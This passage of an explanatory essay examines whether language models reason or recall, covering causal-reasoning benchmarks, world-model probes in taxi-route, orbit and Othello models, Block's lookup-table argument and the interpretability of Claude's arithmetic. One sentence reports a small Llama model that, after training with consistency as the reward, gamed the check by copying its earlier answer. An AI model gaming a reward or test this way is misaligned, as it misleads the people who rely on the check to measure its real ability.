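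Beger and colleagues also looked at puzzles where a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong. Its wrong answer agreed with its own program only 21.1% of the time, so in about four-fifths of these mistakes the model had written a rule that would have given the right answer. The low agreement doesn't by itself show severe self-contradiction, because any wrong answer has to disagree with a program that is correct for every grid.

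However, each task started in a new conversation, so the model couldn't look at that program while it did the other tasks. It had to find the rule again from the examples, and it might not always succeed. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups.

To check how much of the problem was this kind of unreliability, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. When it did each of the five tasks once, it failed at least one 25.5% of the time. When it did a single task five times, it failed at least once 20.2% of the time. Without the task of inventing a new pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. On these puzzles, most of the apparent gap between defining a rule and applying it would also appear if the model repeated the same task.

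## Questions about cause and effect in invented systems

To test reasoning about cause and effect, researchers invent a small system, such as a hospital with made-up recovery rates, explain how its parts affect one another, and ask what would happen if something changed. As with a new ARC puzzle, the model can't look up the answer. Causal facts it has read elsewhere are little help and may even lead it to the wrong answer.

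### Three levels of causal question

Most of these questions follow a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, summarise its three levels, which look like this for a hospital that gives some of its patients a drug:

- Association: did treated patients recover more often than untreated ones?
- Intervention: would more patients recover if doctors treated everyone?
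- Counterfactual: would this patient, who went untreated and didn't recover, have recovered with the drug?

Woodward's "what if things had been different" questions belong to the two higher levels.

Suppose that half of the hospital's patients are severe cases, and that doctors give the drug mostly to them.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery, mild cases | 90% | 80% |
| Recovery, severe cases | 50% | 40% |
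| Share who are severe cases | 80% | 20% |
| Recovery overall | 58% | 72% |

The overall rates come from weighting each group by its share:

treated: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%
untreated: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%

Someone who had stored the rule "choose whatever worked for more patients" would advise against the drug. But the drug adds ten percentage points for mild cases and ten for severe ones. The treated patients did worse only because more of them were very ill to begin with. To find out what would happen if doctors treated everyone, or no one, we have to use the mix of patients in the whole hospital, which is half mild and half severe:

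everyone treated: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%
no one treated: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%

So the hospital should give everyone the drug. "Rung collapse" is Chang and Geng's term for the mistake of answering a question about intervention with evidence about association.

"Always compare like with like" would be a better rule to store, but it also fails if the causal structure is different. Suppose that doctors toss a coin to decide whom to treat, and that "severe" refers to a complication that develops after treatment and that the drug makes more common. The numbers in the table can stay the same, but the overall rates are now the right ones to compare. The drug lowers recovery from 72% to 58%, and the complications it causes are part of that effect. The two hospitals form a minimal pair, and a model can get both right only if it considers whether severity comes before the treatment or results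 from it.

The counterfactual question needs still more information. Of every 100 severe cases in the first hospital, 40 recover without the drug and 50 recover with it. If the drug never prevents a recovery, those 50 include the 40, so it would have saved 10 of the 60 who don't recover untreated, or one in six. But if it helps some patients and harms others, it could have saved as many as 50 of the 60. We couldn't learn which is true even from a perfect trial, because no patient can be both treated and untreated.

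### Causal parrots

In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that language models did well on a range of causal questions. Zečević, Willig and colleagues argued in *Causal Parrots* (2023) that such success needn't involve causal reasoning. They began with a theorem that observational data can't settle questions about intervention without causal assumptions. This seems to imply that a model trained only on existing text could never answer such questions.

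Zečević and colleagues point out that the text a model learns from already contains causal facts. A person could discover that altitude affects temperature by analysing measurements from many places, or could read it on Wikipedia. A model that has learned the Wikipedia sentence can correctly say that it gets colder as you climb. They call such a model a causal parrot because it recites causal facts that other people worked out. The text also contains false claims, which would explain why models are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

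The argument shows how a model could answer causal questions without reasoning, but not that models can't reason. Most people learned from someone else that mountains are cold, and they can still use that fact to decide what to pack. The argument also applies only to facts in the training text, which doesn't include the hospital's recovery rates. However, many tests can't use this difference. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024) covers 39 datasets and tasks, and concludes that a significant share of them test only for causal parrots.

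To limit recall, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote multiple-choice questions about causes and effects in articles published after 1 January 2024. The four models they tested had training data ending between September 2021 and August 2023. All four did much worse on these questions than on older tests. Even Claude 3 Opus, then one of the best models, scored below 70% on a harder version of the new test. Chi and colleagues conclude that the models mostly retrieve causal knowledge instead of working it out.

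The drop fits that conclusion, but it could also mean that the new questions were harder. The hard version was meant to include misleading causal claims, and no one rewrote the older questions to match. Fresh text can also describe familiar causes. For example, a model may never have seen a particular article about a flood in 2024 but may already have read that floods close roads.

### CLadder

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, uses invented systems instead. For each question, a program chooses a causal structure, a set of probabilities and one of ten question types, which together cover all three of Pearl's levels. The program calculates the correct answer, which is always yes or no, and presents the structure, probabilities and question as a short story in English.

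The same causal structure can appear with three kinds of content. In a commonsensical version, smoking might cause lung cancer. In an anti-commonsensical version, smoking might prevent it. In a nonsense version, invented words replace the familiar ones. A causal parrot should do well on the first, badly on the second and no better than chance on the third. A model that works from the structure in the question should do equally well on all three.

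By this standard, recent models aren't causal parrots. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that GPT-5.5, with reasoning on, correctly answered 95.2% of the anti-commonsensical questions and 94.1% of the nonsense ones, compared with 94.2% on CLadder's "easy" set. On new questions from the same program, GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model in the study, scored 93.5%.

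Clarke and colleagues still doubt that these scores reflect causal reasoning, because CLadder's program leaves clues to the answers. A model can answer many questions about the effect of a treatment by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. This is much like the stored rule that fails for the hospital. In another type of question, the answer depends only on whether the question contains a "not". Clarke and colleagues gave such surface features to a random forest, a simple classifier made of decision trees, and it got 87% of the questions right.

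Their results for separate types of question are more favourable to the language models than the overall scores suggest.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Collider bias (a misleading link between two causes of the same thing) | 100% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Whether to compare overall or case by case | 62.2% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
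| Counterfactuals with certain outcomes | 48.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

The random forest did no better than a coin toss on counterfactual questions whose outcomes were certain, while both language models got more than 93% right. The language models also did far better than the random forest on questions about whether to compare patients overall or case by case, the choice that separates the two hospitals, although there were only 74 of these questions. The clues that Clarke and colleagues gave the random forest therefore can't explain the language models' success on these two types of question.

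Subtler clues might still give away the answers. CLadder has been public since 2023, so its questions are probably in many models' training data. Clarke and colleagues trained four open-weight models on 16,000 of them. The models had scored between 52% and 64% before this training, and all four scored above 94% on new questions afterward. Training like this could teach a model the patterns in the program's questions, the correct method, or some of each.

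Clarke and colleagues also deleted the part of each question that describes the causal structure, which lowered the overall accuracy of five leading models by at most 4.2 points. They take this as evidence that the models weren't using the structure, but a model can often guess the structure if the story is about familiar things, just as a reader can guess that patients were severely ill before they received a drug. When Clarke and colleagues deleted some or all of the probabilities instead, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. That suggests recall or guesswork, because the models no longer had enough information to calculate the answer, but it doesn't show how they answer when they have all the information.

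A fairer test would still state the causal structure in the question but alter it, as in the example of the two hospitals, so that the right answer changes while every number stays the same.

### Changing a premise and changing it back

Writing such variants takes work because someone has to find the right answer to each one. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check called double counterfactual consistency that avoids this work. A model answers a question, changes one of its premises and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. The first and third answers should match, whatever the right answer is.

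In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions. A quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analogue and the rest are OLED. Microsoft's Phi-4 model correctly calculated that 25 were OLED. It then added a hypothetical promotion that sold five more smart TVs while the total stayed at 40, which left 20 OLED sets. Finally, it removed the promotion and got 25 again.

Phi-4 failed to reverse its own change to a question about a child's toys, although its arithmetic was right every time. The child had 62 toys. Of these, 48 were blocks, stuffed animals and stacking rings, and the other 14 were bouncy balls. Phi-4 raised the total to 70 and got 22 balls. To reverse the change, it only had to put the total back to 62, but it also changed the number of stuffed animals, on the grounds that they had been miscounted, and got 16 balls.

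Lin and colleagues ran the check on six small open-weight models, using school maths problems, competition maths and short computer programs. On the school problems, most models were accurate more often than they were consistent. Lin and colleagues see this as a sign of memorised answers, but the toy example suggests another explanation. A model could understand the original problem and still be bad at inventing a change and undoing it exactly, as the check requires.

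The check is also too easy because it doesn't test the middle answer. A model that answered 25, 25 and 25 to the television questions would pass without taking the promotion into account. A model that always says "drive" has the same problem, and the remedy is similar, to check that the middle answer changes when it should. A model can also pass by copying, because it writes all three answers in one piece of text and the first is available when it gives the third. Lin and colleagues saw this happen after they trained a small Llama model for too long with matching answers as the reward. They suggest asking the three questions separately when copying is a concern.

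Consistency was more useful as a filter. Lin and colleagues had models try again until their first and third answers matched, which took about four attempts on average. This improved most of the models' scores on school problems with an added condition or an irrelevant detail, though for the Qwen models it worked better when the prompt had no examples with solutions. On altered computer programs, it improved the Llama models' scores but lowered the others.

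### Long what-if questions

People who ask for advice rarely state a complete causal structure. For *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) wrote 220 open-ended questions that don't state one either, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Their sources include the *What If?* series by the xkcd cartoonist and an alternative history forum.

These questions have no single right answer, so Wang and colleagues score the explanation. GPT-5.4 breaks each answer into claims and checks whether the text supports every causal link between them. It also marks the answer against a list of criteria written for that question, such as whether the answer follows the premise and covers the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two. Wang and colleagues also tested the same models on CounterBench, a set of formal counterfactual questions about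 invented systems.

| Model | Open-ended questions (score out of 100) | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.1 | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.3 | 76.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 | 80.0% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did best on the formal questions but came fourth on the open-ended ones, so the two tests seem to measure different abilities. Wang and colleagues also classified the faults in weak answers, meaning those that scored below 60. The most common fault was a gap in the causal chain, which affected from 49% (GPT-5.5) to 70% (DeepSeek) of a model's weak answers. Drifting from the premise, for example by assuming real-world facts, is closer to giving a cached answer than a causal gap is. It affected 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and between 30% and 39% of every other model's.

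GPT-5.5's score of 64.6 doesn't mean that it reasoned correctly 64.6% of the time, because the grader had instructions to reject any link that the answer didn't make explicit and to choose the lower mark when in doubt. An answer could therefore lose points for leaving out an obvious step, or pass the check on causal links with a false mechanism that it explained clearly. No one measured how well people would do. The ranking is more reliable than the scores. Claude Sonnet 5 put the models in the same order when it replaced GPT-5.4 as the grader, and asking GPT-5.5 for longer or shorter answers changed its score by less than a point.

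### Right inside, wrong out loud

A model can also fail a causal question when it already contains the information it needs. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, looked for this in open-weight models from Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek, most of them small and all released well before 2026. They asked each model 80 anti-commonsensical CLadder questions and, as it was about to answer, recorded both its own "yes" or "no" and the answer given by a probe. The probe was a simple classifier they had trained on commonsensical questions to read the answer from the model's internal activity.

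The probe was right at least 96.9% of the time for every model, while the models' own answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time. In one question, the premise is that smoking prevents lung cancer. The probe recovered the answer that follows from this premise, but Qwen2.5-7B gave the opposite one. Ding and Zhang call this gap "causal tongue-tie", and argue that the models encode the right answer but their output follows common sense instead.

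There is reason to doubt that common sense misled Qwen2.5-7B. Its stated answers were right 50% of the time on anti-commonsensical questions and 54% of the time on commonsensical ones. If common sense were causing the errors, the model should have done much better on the commonsensical questions. It seems to have been close to guessing on both kinds.

The probe may also have picked up something other than the answer. Ding and Zhang accept that the answer was partly tied to the format of the question, so they wrote 144 controlled questions that separate real causes from mere correlations and shared causes. The probe got all of these right for Qwen2.5-14B, but the model also answered them all correctly. The questions that provide the best evidence for the probe therefore show no gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's. The probe was also sensitive to wording. When Ding and Zhang trained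 it on one phrasing and tested it on another, it was right only 67% of the time on average.

They then tried to show that the internal information could correct the model's answer. They took 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong and replaced its internal activity with activity from similar questions that it got right. This corrected 24 of the answers, compared with 13 when the activity came from a random question. But they made the replacement in the model's last layer, at the point where it chooses its next word. Activity copied from there already contains the answer to the question it came from, so the result doesn't show that the model's own activity contained the right answer to the original question.

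Asking the question in another way gives better evidence. Qwen2.5-7B got 26% right when Ding and Zhang asked whether one thing caused another, but 99% when it had to choose between two arrows showing which thing affects which. The correct arrow was always option A, so a bias toward A would have raised the score. Such a bias can't fully explain the result, because the same model scored below 40% when option A was "Yes" and option B was "No". Choosing an arrow may be an easier task, but the model had clearly picked up something about the causal structure that its yes-or-no answers didn't reveal.

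GPT-5.5's results on CounterBench also differ widely between studies. Wang and colleagues report 83.6%. Clarke and colleagues, who asked for one-word answers, report 51.9% without reasoning and 50.3% with it, and use this to argue that success on CLadder doesn't carry over to other tests. But every commercial model they tried scored about 50%, including the much older GPT-3.5, which suggests a problem with the prompt or the scoring. The 83.6% score doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 reasons, because a random forest that Clarke and colleagues trained on surface clues from CLadder scored 79% on CounterBench.

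A wrong answer to a causal question is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge, especially if the answer is a single word. Before drawing that conclusion, a researcher should at least ask again in a different format and let the model reason first. If the model then answers correctly, it had the information, but the original question didn't elicit it.

Causal understanding includes acting on the reason. If a model gives a patient the wrong answer about whether to take the drug, information that only a probe can read doesn't help the patient. The difference between lacking a fact and not using it matters more to developers, because a model that lacks the fact needs to learn it, while a model that has it may need only a better prompt or time to reason.

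## Correct routes without a correct map, and correct orbits without the law of gravity

Ding and Zhang used a probe to look for a single yes-or-no answer inside a model. A more ambitious question is whether a model contains a world model, an internal representation of a domain's structure that would let it answer many different questions about it. A street map is a simple example. With one, either of Plato's guides could still find a way to Larissa when a flood closed the usual road.

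Two studies led by Keyon Vafa looked for world models in two domains whose true structure is already known, the streets of Manhattan and the motion of planets. The models' answers were nearly always right in both, but Vafa's teams concluded that the models had not learned the underlying structure. Other researchers have since looked inside the same kinds of model and partly disagree.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

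In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, on routes between points in Manhattan. Each route listed a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. The models never saw the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from the shortest routes, a second from routes that would be shortest if the distances were slightly different, and a third from random wandering.

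All three models did well on the usual measures. Their next turns were legal almost 100% of the time, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest.

A legal next turn is weak evidence that a model has a map, though. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

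They therefore wrote two tests that look several turns ahead:

1. The compression test takes two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination still to reach. Any series of turns that is legal after one route is also legal after the other, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. (It "accepts" a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1%.)
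2. The distinction test takes routes that lead to different situations. It finds the shortest series of turns that are legal in one but not the other, and checks whether the model can tell them apart.

A model has to pass both tests, as with a minimal pair, because a model that accepted every turn would pass the first. Vafa and colleagues also forced detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination.

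| Trained on | Compression | Distinction (share of differences found) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Nearly shortest routes | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The model that was good at finding the shortest route could hardly cope with detours. The model trained on random wandering handled them much better, but it still failed the compression test half the time. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by its routes, the map had flyovers that don't exist and streets labelled north-west that ran east. They then drew a map from correct routes, with random mistakes added at the same rate as the model's own errors, and it was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's map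 was incoherent, and that a few random mistakes couldn't explain it.

### A good map and a poor sense of position

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a good map in the internal activity of the random-wandering model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from this activity at least 90% of the time. They could also usually tell which intersection each street led to.

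They then tested whether the model uses this map. When a taxi was one turn from its destination, they replaced the model's internal record of the taxi's position with the record for another intersection, also one turn away but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 trials, the model chose the turn that would have been right from the new position. It did so in only 8% of trials when they substituted a random intersection.

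According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model makes mistakes because it loses track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, and when the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for a different intersection can become stronger. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual position. The signal is weakest when a ride has already been long and the destination is still far away, which almost never happened in training.

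This changes what the compression test means. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which had failed the test. In every pair, the model's internal activity encoded the correct intersection for both routes. The failures came later, when the model lost track of its position on the difficult continuations. The comparison with random mistakes doesn't rule out this explanation either, because a driver who gets lost makes different mistakes from one who occasionally mishears a direction.

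Losing its place may not fully explain the model's incoherent map. Boosting the signal for the correct position raised the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69. Vafa and colleagues also found similarly incoherent maps when the trips resembled those in training, where the model should get lost less often.

The other two models did much worse. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-route model and 17.1% in the nearly-shortest one. (An earlier probe by Vafa and colleagues had identified the current intersection in over 90% of cases for both models, so the figures depend on the method.) The model that gave the best directions therefore seems to have had one of the worst maps. Random routes are inefficient, but they expose a model to many more streets. The training task also matters. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers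 Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a model that also learned to predict its own next internal state reached a compression score of 0.71.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses. This let astronomers predict where a planet would be, but not why. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

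Newton's law of gravity gives the force between a planet and its star as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. We can also use the law to calculate things that the shape of an orbit doesn't show, such as how hard the star is pulling on the planet at each moment.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to see whether it would get as far as Newton. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly. To find out what it had learned, they used what they call an inductive-bias probe. A few examples never fully determine a rule, so anyone who learns from them has to fill the gaps with assumptions, and an inductive bias is a tendency to fill them in a particular way. The probe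 works as follows:

1. Researchers list the facts that determine what happens in the domain, which together make up its state. For orbits, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They invent a small task whose answers depend only on the state.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the model, which means training it further, on a few examples of the task.
4. They see what answers it gives for new cases.
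5. They repeat this with many tasks, and check whether cases with similar states get similar answers and cases with different states get different ones.

With 100 such tasks, the orbit model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet, then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems.

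| Sample | Best-fitting formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1 ÷ sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] ÷ (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 ÷ m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |
| Newton's law | m₁ × m₂ ÷ r² |

Three of the formulas don't include distance. All the predictions came from one fine-tuned model, so the table is better evidence that the predictions were poor than that the model contains five laws of gravity. The search program could combine sines, cosines and exponentials, so if the predictions were poor, it might find a different odd formula in each sample. The task was possible, because the same search found Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method that had access to the true state.

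### Did the test erase what it was looking for?

That simple method wasn't a neural network, so it couldn't show whether fine-tuning damages knowledge that a network already has. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning does cause such damage. They repeated the orbit experiment and used a simple probe to read the force from the model's internal activity without changing the model. The probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The same kind of probe reached only 0.45 when applied to the raw positions, so the model's processing had made the force easier to read. After full fine-tuning, the correlation between the model's predictions and the true force was only 0.05.

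Internò and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. They say that training on so little variety discarded the model's information about speed and distance. This may explain why the model did badly on our solar system, which has only one star. It explains the five formulas less well, because Vafa and colleagues report fine-tuning for those on 9,000 simulated systems with stars of many masses. The formula that Internò and colleagues recovered was also only partly right. It had a 1/r² term, but that term was added to other terms instead of multiplied by the masses.

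A probe tests whether someone can extract the force from the model, while fine-tuning tests whether the model uses the force when learning a new task. A useful control would be to fine-tune a network already known to use Newton's law and see whether it passes.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. At the start of training, the model had no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and it never fully learned the layout. Without accurate positions, it couldn't work out distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

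Liu and colleagues trained new models on exact coordinates. A model that could see the last 100 positions represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, so it had become something like Kepler. With only the last two positions, the reverse was true. Two positions are enough because, over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

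The first two terms give the place where the planet would be if nothing pulled on it, and the last term is the effect of gravity.

The same equation is also a reason for caution, because it can be rearranged to give the acceleration as a simple combination of three positions. A probe might therefore find the direction and strength of the pull in any model that predicts the next position well and still stores the last two. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) requires evidence that a supposed world model isn't a trivial consequence of the data or the task, and this result may not meet that standard.

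The Kepler-like model also made the more accurate predictions. Training a model to predict orbits therefore does not particularly favour Newton's law, and researchers who want a model to learn the law may have to design the training for that purpose.

### Reading and editing an Othello board

In the board game Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so one move can alter many squares. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being shown a board or told the rules.

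The researchers trained a probe to read the board state from the model's internal activity. They then edited that activity to represent a different board, and the model's predictions changed to match. This is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy alone, because it shows that the model uses its representation of the board to choose moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the model labels each disc "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. This is convenient because the same rules then apply on every turn.

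Researchers dispute how the model works out the state of the board. Some who studied its components in 2024 concluded that it uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, though they couldn't rule out that it also uses a more general method. Others have found similar collections of rules in models that do arithmetic.

The two accounts are compatible. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a model that first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves, and the model could use the local rules to make the update. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that a network uses a world model if its output depends on the world through an internal representation of the world's state. Othello-GPT seems to do this, however it builds the board. But a model that relies on local rules may get the board wrong in a position that none of them covers.

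Vafa and colleagues were more sceptical in their 2025 study. When they trained an Othello model to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. They suggest that such models learn just enough about the board to choose a legal move. Beckmann and colleagues found something similar in the taxi model, which represents intersections in similar ways if they have the same legal turns. This helps explain how a model can get lost and still pass a test of its next turn, since a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one too.

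But some of the 2025 study's results suggest that its Othello transformer had learned a good deal about the board. On the inductive-bias probe, learning to play Othello made the transformer no better at giving the same answer for the same board (it scored 0.70, against 0.71 for an untrained network). But when both were trained to say which colour had more discs, the Othello-trained model was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. The probe may underestimate how well a model's knowledge transfers, because its tasks gave each board a random label, whereas counting discs is a more natural use of a board.

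### From small models to general ones

Most of these networks learned from scratch on a single kind of sequence, so the results apply most directly to specialised scientific models, such as those that predict protein shapes or the properties of new compounds. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* gives both as examples of current uses. A general language model has been trained on text about Newton's law and Othello, so it may succeed where a small model fails, but it may also just repeat that text.

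The 2024 study provides some direct evidence about general models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people in three chairs, but scored only 0.21 on the compression test. When two sets of clues left the same seating plans open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible.

In the 2025 study, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro saw 450 positions of a planet around its sun, with the force given for ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although someone who suspected gravity would need very little arithmetic. The masses don't change within one solar system, so the force multiplied by r² should always be the same. In the example prompt, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the force is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵, and it ends at (−20.28, −15.66):

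first position: r² = 26.06² + 7.01² ≈ 728.3
force × r² = 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ × 728.3 ≈ 0.0212
last position: r² = 20.28² + 15.66² ≈ 656.5
force = 0.0212 ÷ 656.5 ≈ 3.23 × 10⁻⁵

All three models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so they seem to have failed to recognise when it applies. But the experiment used only five solar systems, and the models are well over a year old.

To rule out recitation, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes an invented world in which a steady push produces a steady speed instead of an acceleration. The model gets 12 observations and has to find the rules without using words such as "mass" or "gravity". In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a model runs its own experiments in simulated worlds with hidden force laws. The benchmark scores its predictions and explanation separately, so a model that predicted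 orbits well without finding the law would score well only on prediction.

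## How a model adds 36 and 59, seen from inside

In theory, a machine could pass any test of conversation using only cached answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a team of programmers who write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour and store them all in a simple machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. Its replies always make sense, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

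The machine would also pass a paired test, because the programmers would have stored a conversation about the gift card as well as one about the car wash. Block therefore argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. In another of Block's examples, a man called Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and looks like a genius until we learn that he is copying each one's moves against the other.

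The obvious objection is that the table would be far too big. Block considers an estimate that allows for 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and about 100 sentences in an hour:

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations

That is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. Logical possibility may be enough for an argument about what intelligence is, but someone testing a real model only needs to rule out machines that could physically exist.

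Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, works out how long a conversation such a machine could handle. People speak about 200 words a minute, and each word carries about 5 bits of information, which makes 16.7 bits a second. The number of possible conversations therefore doubles 16.7 times every second. A ball of computer memory with a radius of one mile, storing a terabit in each cubic centimetre, would hold about 2⁹⁴ bits. Even at one bit per conversation, it would run out after

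94 ÷ 16.7 ≈ 5.6 seconds

Even with the densest storage Shieber considers, which far exceeds what physics allows, the limit is only about 27 seconds. Making the machine bigger wouldn't help, because signals would take too long to cross it.

So a model that answers well on a huge range of questions must contain something more compact than a table. According to McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, Dowe and Hájek would require a program to be of reasonable size to pass the test, so that it has to compress its information about the world. McDermott doubts that even the giant table would be as stupid as Block thinks, since a computer could in principle generate it by working out all of an intelligent program's replies beforehand.

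A system can be compact without understanding, though. Block suggests that a much smaller table plus some conversational tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and stop listening. The argument from size also doesn't rule out memorization on narrow tasks. There are only 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a model with billions of parameters could store every answer. To find out whether it does, researchers have to look inside the model.

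### Two paths to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. One of the problems they gave it was 36 + 59.

A network's basic units are its neurons, which are more or less active depending on the input. Lindsey and colleagues found neurons hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they used a "replacement model", a second network that imitates part of the first but is built from 30 million units called features. A feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9.

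They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features affected one another on the way to a particular answer. The method, which a companion paper called *Circuit Tracing* introduces, works roughly like this:

1. Researchers run a question through the replacement model and record which features are active. Where its activity differs from the original model's, they add a correction, which nobody can interpret.
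2. They calculate how much each active feature raised or lowered the activity of later features and the probability of the answer.
3. They delete the features and links that made little difference, and group features with similar meanings.
4. They check the result on the original model by suppressing or boosting a group of features and seeing whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths, which run at the same time. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5.

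The two paths give the answer only when combined. The closest numbers to 92 that end in 5 are 85, which is 7 away, and 95, which is 3 away, so the answer is 95.

The rough estimate does the same job as carrying in the method taught at school. A pupil who adds 6 and 9 but forgets to carry the 1 will get 85. Claude's graph has no carrying step, and the rough estimate rules out 85 instead. In this simplified picture, the estimate doesn't need to be very accurate, but if it had been below 90, the answer would have been 85.

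Claude has memorised part of this method. Lindsey and colleagues call the feature that links 6 and 9 to a final 5 a "lookup table" feature, and note that many people have also memorised the sums of single digits. But there are only 100 pairs of digits, and Claude can use the same few entries in thousands of larger sums.

Claude uses the same feature where nobody has asked it to add anything, which is the best evidence that this is more than a stored answer. One example is a list of academic references that includes volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus the volume number, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. The feature for 6 and 9 was active when Claude predicted the year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. The original feature was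 also active in a table of astronomical measurements. Earlier observations in the table had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and Claude predicted that one starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45.

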